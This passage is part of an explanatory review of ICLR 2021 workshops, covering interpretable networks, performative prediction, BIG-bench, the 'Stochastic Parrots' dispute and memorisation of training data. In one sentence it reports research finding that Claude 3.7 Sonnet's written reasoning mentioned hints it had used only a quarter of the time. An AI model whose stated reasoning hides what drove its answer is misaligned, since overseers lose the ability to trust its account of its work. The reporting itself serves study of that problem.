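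2. For each prototype, which is a list of the same length, the network finds the closest cell and the squared distance d² to it.
3. It converts the distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + 0.0001)), which is high when the two nearly match.
4. It multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

Suppose a bird picture's closest cells are at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5 from two cardinal prototypes, a crest and a beak, and 1 and 2 from two woodpecker prototypes. The similarity scores are about 2.40 and 1.10 for the cardinal and 0.69 and 0.41 for the woodpecker. With every weight at 1, the cardinal scores higher, with a total of 3.50 against 1.10. During training, the method repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of its class. A user can therefore see the training picture's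 crest that the network compared with this bird's, and that comparison is part of the calculation itself.

On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most about 3.5 percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes, and sometimes higher. This is evidence against the common belief that interpretable models must be much less accurate, at least for tasks where the parts of an object are informative. Rudin's second proposal, concept whitening, transforms a network's internal numbers so that each chosen concept has its own axis.

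Interpretable designs have problems too. The network's similarity scores may not match what people see. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to a picture, including ordinary JPEG compression, could greatly alter ProtoPNet's scores. A year later Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested both post hoc explanations and prototype networks on people. Participants tended to trust predictions that came with an explanation, even when the predictions were wrong, and neither kind of explanation let them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

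Finale Doshi-Velez, another speaker, had seen something similar among doctors. In a 2021 study by Maia Jacobs, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients with and without a model's recommendations. The recommendations did not significantly improve their choices, and when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, their choices got worse.

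Later work supported the sceptics. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, several widely used post hoc explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the model's output.

By 2025 the dispute had moved to language models. The sparse autoencoder, a popular technique, breaks a model's internal activity into many components that people can try to name. Thomas Heap and colleagues repeated the idea of the 2018 test and found that the technique gave similarly interpretable components for language models with random parameters and for trained ones. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They put hints in questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint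 when the model had used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time on average.

Rudin's approach also has a counterpart for language models. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the parameters were zero, leaving few enough connections to trace by hand. The models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the researchers had not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. The case for interpretable design is fairly strong for image classifiers, but nobody had shown by then that it was possible for the largest language models, so researchers still had to rely on methods applied after training.

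### Models that change what they predict

Moritz Hardt of the University of California, Berkeley, talked about predictions that influence what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and colleagues call this performative prediction. It is a kind of distribution shift that the model itself causes.

Suppose a website publishes an estimate θ of the average price of a second-hand bicycle. Sellers partly base their prices on the estimate, so the average price becomes 10 + 0.5θ. The website regularly retrains its model to predict the latest average. If the first estimate is 0, sellers charge 10 on average, and the next estimate is 10. The average then becomes 15, then 17.5, and the estimates approach 20. An estimate of 20 leads to an average price of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes the estimate.

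This is a stable point: a model that is the best possible one for the data that appear once it is in use. In symbols, if D(θ) is the distribution of the data when θ is deployed and L is the loss, θ is stable when

θ minimises the average of L(z, θ′) over all choices of θ′, with z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining does not always lead to such a point. If sellers followed the estimate more closely and the average were 10 + 1.5θ, the estimates would go 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and grow without limit. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

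s < γ/β

The sensitivity of the data, s, is the furthest the distribution can move when θ moves by one unit. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For the bicycle website, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and s is 0.5, so the condition holds and each round halves the distance to 20. The condition would fail if s were 1.5.

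A stable model can look perfectly accurate because its predictions have changed the outcomes to match. In this example, bicycles would cost 10 without the website. A stable point also isn't always the best choice, even for accuracy. Suppose a higher estimate also makes prices more varied, so that their variance equals θ. With an estimate of 20, the average squared error is 20. With an estimate of 18, the average price is 19, so the estimate is off by 1, but the average squared error is only 1 + 18 = 19. Retraining never finds this better value, because each round treats the current data as fixed.

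Hardt compared this approach with strategic classification, which explains why the data change by assuming that individuals have perfect information, including knowledge of the decision rule, and always change their own details when it benefits them. Performative prediction avoids these assumptions but requires knowing how strongly the whole population will respond, which is hard to measure before deployment. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, Do, Joachims and colleagues organised a related workshop, *Responsible Decision Making in Dynamic Environments*.

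### Fairness without group labels

Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto connected fairness with domain generalisation, the attempt to train models that also work on data from new sources. A model that is accurate on average may fail in one hospital or for one ethnic group, and the remedy in both cases is to look at its performance on each group separately. Methods for domain generalisation usually need to know which source each example came from. Some fairness methods do not need group labels, and Zemel applied the same idea to domain generalisation.

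Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Zemel published the method in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2021). It first trains an ordinary model, then looks for a way to divide the training data so that this model's behaviour differs as much as possible between the parts. It then trains a new model to use only patterns that hold in every part.

Suppose a model must tell low digits from high ones, and in 80 of 100 training pictures the low digits are green and the high ones red. The other 20 have the colours swapped. An ordinary model may learn to go by colour, and so get the 80 right and the 20 wrong. The method separates these two sets without anyone having labelled them. Colour predicts opposite answers in the two sets, so the new model has to rely on shape. In a standard test where the link between colour and digit reverses after training, ordinary training gave less than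 20 percent accuracy and the new method nearly 70. That was slightly more than a method that used hand-made groups.

The method depends on the first model relying on a misleading feature. If that model has already learned to use shape, the division may separate the data by shape, and the new model will then avoid the feature it needs. Zemel acknowledged in the abstract that some ways of dividing the data make generalisation worse. In 2022 Yong Lin and colleagues proved that, without extra information or assumptions, no method can in general learn such lasting patterns from undivided data. Inferring groups is therefore a useful fallback where labels are missing or the law forbids collecting them, but it cannot guarantee fairness to a particular group.

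### Everyday users and robots

Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argued that expert audits miss biases that appear only in daily use. She proposed "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users look for harmful behaviour and investigate it together. In 2020, for example, Twitter users posted test pictures and noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter's analysis, published in the same month as the workshop, found a 4 percent difference in favour of white people and 8 percent in favour of women. Such audits work well when everyone can see the output and try again, but a rejected loan applicant sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Where bias is hard to remove, Eslami suggested making users aware of it, though this leaves them to correct for it themselves.

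Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University discussed robots and self-driving cars that share space with people. A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles may wait forever to change lanes. Sadigh's models include how people react to the car. For example, the driver behind will probably slow down if the car edges over. One approach models the encounter as a game between the car and the driver, which takes a lot of computation. Another, which takes less, learns a compact summary of the other party's strategy from past encounters. Both approaches let a robot deliberately influence people, and a wrong prediction of a driver's reaction could cause a collision.

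### What safety meant at the workshop

Sadigh's talk was the closest to safety in the everyday sense of avoiding physical injury. Most of the other speakers were concerned with wrong or unfair decisions that go unnoticed. Priya Donti of Carnegie Mellon extended responsibility to the climate, counting both the energy that models use and the effects of their applications, such as making oil cheaper to extract. None of the eleven abstracts mentions AI that escapes human control, although the security workshop had included that subject in its call for papers.

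ICLR's page for the workshop lists seven groups of questions. One group is about what anyone can guarantee about deep neural networks, and the programme offered little on this. Even Hardt's convergence condition requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere as the parameters change, and the losses of deep networks do not. Mehrnaz Mofakhami, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Gauthier Gidel extended the result to neural networks in 2023, under different assumptions. The organisers had also asked for a general framework for balancing one goal against another, but the speakers and papers supplied only good individual cases of trade-offs.

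Eric Rice, the professor of social work, gave a more practical answer to the question about using insights from the social sciences, describing HIV prevention among homeless young people in Los Angeles. Outreach workers can train only a few of them to pass on advice to their friends, so Rice's team used an algorithm to choose the few whose friendships would spread it furthest. In a trial with 713 young people, one kind of risky sexual behaviour fell significantly in the groups where the algorithm chose the trainees, but not in those where the team picked the most popular people.

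## The workshop on enormous language models

At the time of the Workshop on Enormous Language Models, the best-known large language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented a year earlier. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, without further training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) describes a meeting in October 2020 at which researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere discussed GPT-3's limits and effects.

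The organisers of ICLR's *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, who included researchers from Google and OpenAI, asked whether scaling would produce models that outperform people on every text-based task or would run into limits. They also asked about the legal and ethical problems of training on web pages.

### An extrapolation from GPT-3

Models saturate a benchmark when their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between them. The organisers extrapolated from existing results and estimated that models with 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more parameters (1,000 to 100,000 times as many) would saturate most benchmarks of the day. Starting from GPT-3, this meant between 175 trillion and 17.5 quadrillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, while models at the two ends of that range would take up 350 terabytes and 35 petabytes.

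Later models did well on the benchmarks without anything like this growth. MMLU, which was presented in the main programme of ICLR 2021, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GPT-3 got about 44 percent of them right. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which came out on 2 April 2026 according to Vals AI's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters. NVIDIA's *gemma 4 31b it* lists its score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the test, as 85.2 percent.

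The organisers were right that models would beat the benchmarks but badly wrong about how large those models would need to be. They based their estimate only on the number of parameters. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that a model with 70 billion parameters could beat one with 280 billion, using the same amount of computing, if it trained on about four times as much text. Developers later added training on human feedback and taught models to reason at length before answering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay hard for years are now saturated within months.

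### Tasks instead of papers

Participants in the workshop submitted tasks instead of papers. Each task was meant to measure something people can do that large language models might do poorly. Teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run the tasks on their best kinds of model, in sizes from tens of thousands of parameters to hundreds of billions, and to study how the results changed with size. People who could not afford to train a large model could therefore help test one, though they depended on the companies to run the tasks.

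The tasks became the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench, named after Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. The organisers presented first results on 7 May 2021 in the ICLR session *Overview of BIG-bench results*. Aarohi Srivastava and colleagues published the finished benchmark in June 2022, with 204 tasks from about 450 authors at 132 institutions. The subjects range from linguistics and physics to childhood development and social bias. In one task, the model must guess a film from a row of emojis.

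Some months after the workshop, a forum commenter noticed that the project's web page no longer mentioned OpenAI and inferred that the company had partly or fully withdrawn. It had not withdrawn completely, since the published results cover its GPT models. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports six model families in the project's records: GPT-3, four from Google and one from DeepMind.

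Contributors chose how to score their own tasks, for instance by the share of answers that matched the correct one exactly. To average across tasks, the organisers converted each result to a common scale:

score = 100 × (raw − low) / (high − low)

Here "low" is a poor result, such as the one expected from guessing, and "high" is a very good one. On a task with four choices, guessing gets 25 percent right, so a model that gets 40 percent right scores 100 × (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20. The best models in the 2022 paper scored below 20 on average.

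The organisers also had people attempt the tasks, let them search the web, and recorded the average and best human scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), these raters also checked that the problems were well constructed. The average rater is a modest standard for specialised tasks that most people know very little about, such as matching Swahili proverbs to English ones. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the best models had already beaten the average rater on 65 percent of the tasks.

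### Gradual and sudden improvement

On some BIG-bench tasks, scores rose steadily as models grew. Most of these tasks, such as answering factual questions, depend on knowledge. On others, small models did no better than guessing, but scores rose sharply past a certain size. Many of these tasks, such as arithmetic with an unfamiliar twist, need several steps. Sudden improvement would be a problem for safety because developers could not tell from a small model what a larger one would be able to do.

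Part of the suddenness comes from the scoring, which can make steady improvement look like a leap. Suppose the answer is a five-digit number that counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole number right 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy per digit, that rises to 33 percent, and at 95 percent, to 77 percent.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) examined six BIG-bench tasks with apparent leaps in performance. In all six, the loss was already falling while the models' scores were still close to random. The small models were improving in a way their scores did not reflect, although this gave no straightforward way to predict when the scores would start to rise. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues went further and argued that such leaps might be a mirage caused by the choice of metric, which *Agentic Large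 Language Models* (2026) still treats as an unresolved challenge. The argument is a good one about what happens inside the models, but it is less reassuring in practice, because an answer with only four correct digits is no use to someone who needs the whole number.

To test how predictable the scores were, Ye and colleagues trained a small network on most of the 56,143 BIG-bench results they had collected. The network then predicted the rest from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of examples in the prompt. Its predictions accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation. It did almost as well on tasks known for sudden improvement (94 percent) as on the others (95 percent).

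This was a fairly easy test, because the network's training data often included the same model doing the same task with a different number of examples. When the researchers held back whole model families and whole tasks together, the figure dropped to 86 percent. Larger models were also harder to predict than smaller ones, which is a problem for forecasting the performance of the next and largest model.

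### Bias in ambiguous questions

BIG-bench also found that larger models tended to show more social bias when the context was ambiguous. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that either a boy or a girl "will grow up to be a good doctor". Nothing in the sentence favours either, so any preference must come from the training text, in which more doctors are men. A model that has learned the patterns in its training text more thoroughly will also reproduce this one more faithfully.

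Later studies found the same pattern in other languages. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) tested models on ambiguous questions in Spanish and Catalan. On the Spanish questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM was the most accurate model, while the 9-billion version was much less accurate and more biased. But *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) points to cases in BIG-bench where bias levelled off or fell as models grew. Srivastava and colleagues found that suitable prompt wording could reduce bias.

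### Harder versions

In late 2022 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues collected tasks that were still hard for models into a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. As *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains, they dropped tasks with too few examples, no human baseline or complicated scoring, and then every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23. The team also reported that OpenAI's Codex model beat the average rater on 17 of these when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that examples with faulty reasoning helped almost as much, so the models were not simply copying good logic.

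By 2025 the leading models scored above 90 percent, and researchers at Google DeepMind created BIG-Bench Extra Hard by replacing each of the 23 tasks with a harder one testing a similar skill. Their main measure was the harmonic mean, which is lower when performance is uneven. A model that scores 80 percent on one task and 5 percent on another has a plain average of 42.5 percent but a harmonic mean of 9.4 percent. labindex, an online catalogue of AI research, lists the best harmonic means at the time as 44.8 percent for a reasoning model and 9.8 percent for a general one.

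On a plain average, the best model of 2025 scored 54.2 percent. A year later, Gemma 4 31B reached 74.4 percent, up from 19.3 percent for its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B. Other open models score much lower. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports between 7.9 and 20.3 percent for five of them, though some of these figures reflect formatting as much as reasoning. For one model, the software could not find a final answer in 58 percent of the responses. Wrong labels, like those Northcutt and colleagues found in other test sets, can also distort scores, especially near the top of the scale.

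### "Stochastic Parrots"

Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, the workshop's best-known criticism of scaling. They wrote it with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. Its main arguments concern cost, data and meaning.

Training large models takes a great deal of energy and money. The benefits go mostly to speakers of well-served languages such as English, while the climate damage falls first on places like the Maldives. The cost also excludes researchers without wealthy sponsors.

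A huge collection of web pages can still lack diversity. GPT-2's training pages, for instance, came from links posted on Reddit, and surveys had found that about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men and a similar share were under 30. Filters can make this worse, since one that deletes pages containing sexual words also deletes pages where gay and transgender people describe their own lives. If a collection is too big to document, nobody can know what it contains.

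The third argument gave the paper its title. On this view, a language model strings words together based on how likely they are to follow each other, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning and may trust fluent text that nobody takes responsibility for. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to weigh the costs before they start and to collect only as much data as they can document.

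Critics answered all three arguments. On energy, David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, calculated in April 2021 that a widely quoted estimate used in the paper was 88 times too high. Their own estimate for training GPT-3 was still about 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg thought that the paper was one-sided and that size was the wrong target, since a small model trained on the same pages would have many of the same faults. That is true of faults that come from the data, but results on BIG-bench's ambiguous questions suggest that size can also add to bias, and research on memorisation found a clearer effect of size on privacy.

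The dispute about meaning is harder to settle. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its predicted moves changed to suit the new position. A system that only predicts sequences can therefore learn to represent what the sequences are about, at least for a simple game with fixed rules. But Bender defines meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate, so a board represented inside the model does not count as meaning. People who accept her definition can acknowledge everything a model does and still call it a parrot, so the argument about meaning is little help in predicting what models will be able to do.

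### The dispute at Google

Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team together. According to the abstract of Gebru's invited talk at the main conference, *Moving beyond the fairness rhetoric in machine learning*, Google asked for a retraction of the paper, then fired Gebru on 2 December 2020, citing an email about the company's treatment of women and Black people. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, said publicly that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication".

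Google disputed this account, maintaining that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation. Dean also complained that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. On 19 February 2021 Google fired Mitchell for what it described as breaches of its security rules and code of conduct. Mitchell, who was on ICLR's Ethics Review Committee, appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note in the paper, an employer made some of the seven authors remove their names.

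Gebru spoke on 3 May, the first day of the conference, and used these events to illustrate the paper's main points. She accused leaders of organisations of denying the harm their technology does while publishing papers on fairness at conferences such as ICLR. In a comment reproduced by AIhub (2021), Bender said she was pleased that the talk credited "our retracted co-authors". On 7 May, eleven weeks after Mitchell's dismissal, Bender and McMillan-Major presented the paper at a workshop that Google researchers had helped to organise.

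### Personal details in the training data

Nicholas Carlini of Google gave a talk on evidence that large language models memorise more of their training data than many researchers had assumed. Those researchers had expected little memorisation because the models do almost as well on new text as on the text they trained on. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, checked 1,800 passages that they suspected GPT-2 had memorised, and found that 604 were word-for-word copies of its training data. Of these, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 16 gave contact details of private individuals. The co-authors included Alina Oprea, who spoke at the security workshop, and Dawn Song, one of its organisers.

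GPT-2's training data came from the public web, so none of this was secret, but someone who posts a phone number on a software project's page does not expect a chatbot to repeat it elsewhere. The model had also memorised some text that had since disappeared from the web. In one test, the largest version of GPT-2 memorised over 18 times as much as the smallest.

The 604 copies were only a lower limit, and later work found far more. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. Across models of the same family, ten times as many parameters raised the memorised share of a test sample by 19 percentage points. (The sample deliberately included many passages that occurred repeatedly in the training data, so the trend matters more than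 the level.)

To test whether larger models were just better at guessing how a passage continues, the researchers gave the same passages to a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on other data. It reproduced about 6 percent of them, compared with 40 percent for the model trained on them, so memorisation accounts for most of the effect. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported over 10,000 memorised examples from ChatGPT, so the problem also affected a commercial product.

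Models memorise repeated passages more often, so developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data, though this misses some passages. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any one example, gives a firmer guarantee, but it usually makes models less accurate and slower to train.

### Copyright, toxic text and an open model

Memorised text can be a copyright problem as well as a privacy problem. Thomas Margoni, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, gave a talk on copyright and joined ICLR's panel *Bias, safety, copyright, and efficiency* (2021). EU countries had until June 2021 to adopt rules that let research organisations copy works for computer analysis if they can lawfully read them. The rules also let everyone else do this unless the owner objects, but they did not settle what happens when a model repeats a work. In November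 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were unlawful copies and that the copyright exception for computer analysis did not cover them.

Emily Dinan of Facebook AI Research, another panelist, worked on toxic output from chatbots. Later in 2021, Dinan and colleagues distinguished between a chatbot that produces offensive text itself, one that agrees with a user's offensive remark, and one that gives dangerous advice, for example in a medical emergency. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) measured the first problem and found very little toxic text on ordinary tasks, though the rate depended on the prompt. Counting offensive passages does not measure the other two problems, since bad medical advice can be worded politely.

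Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, presented a plan for researchers to build a large model in the open. The project, BigScience, began with smaller models. BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models* records a run with 13 billion parameters and another with 104 billion, done partly to learn how to deal with unstable training. The final model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. According to *BLOOM* (2022), hundreds of researchers took part, and training lasted three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government.

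McMillan-Major and Mitchell both contributed to BLOOM. The project met one demand of "Stochastic Parrots" by documenting where its training data came from, and its licence prohibited certain harmful uses. The project did not follow the paper's advice to question the size of language models.

### What would larger models be able to do?

Bender, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, and the language researchers Yejin Choi and Mike Lewis spoke on the second panel, *Extrapolating the abilities of language models* (ICLR, 2021). Choi and Gopnik, who also gave talks, both had reasons to doubt that size alone would be enough, though their reasons differed from Bender's.

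Choi works on common sense, the everyday knowledge that people seldom write down because everyone has it, so training on more text may not supply it. Shortly before the workshop, Choi and colleagues had trained a fairly small model on a purpose-built collection of such facts, such as what people probably want or feel after an event. Human judges accepted its statements about 12 percentage points more often than GPT-3's, although GPT-3 had over 430 times as many parameters. The comparison favoured the small model, which had been trained for this task, while GPT-3 was given only a few examples. Even so, the result showed that the right data could make up for a great deal of size, as later happened with general models too.

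Gopnik studies how children learn. Children learn from other people, but they also experiment and discover things nobody has told them. Gopnik compares language models to writing and libraries, saying that they pass on what people already know and are neither intelligent nor unintelligent in themselves. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and several language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is more closely associated with drawing, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults were better than most of the models at this kind of problem.

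Those models are now old. Gemma 4 31B gets about three quarters of the answers right on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which includes tasks on learning new rules from examples. This is evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. It is weaker evidence against Gopnik's point about experiment, because the benchmark supplies the examples, whereas a child has to decide what to try.
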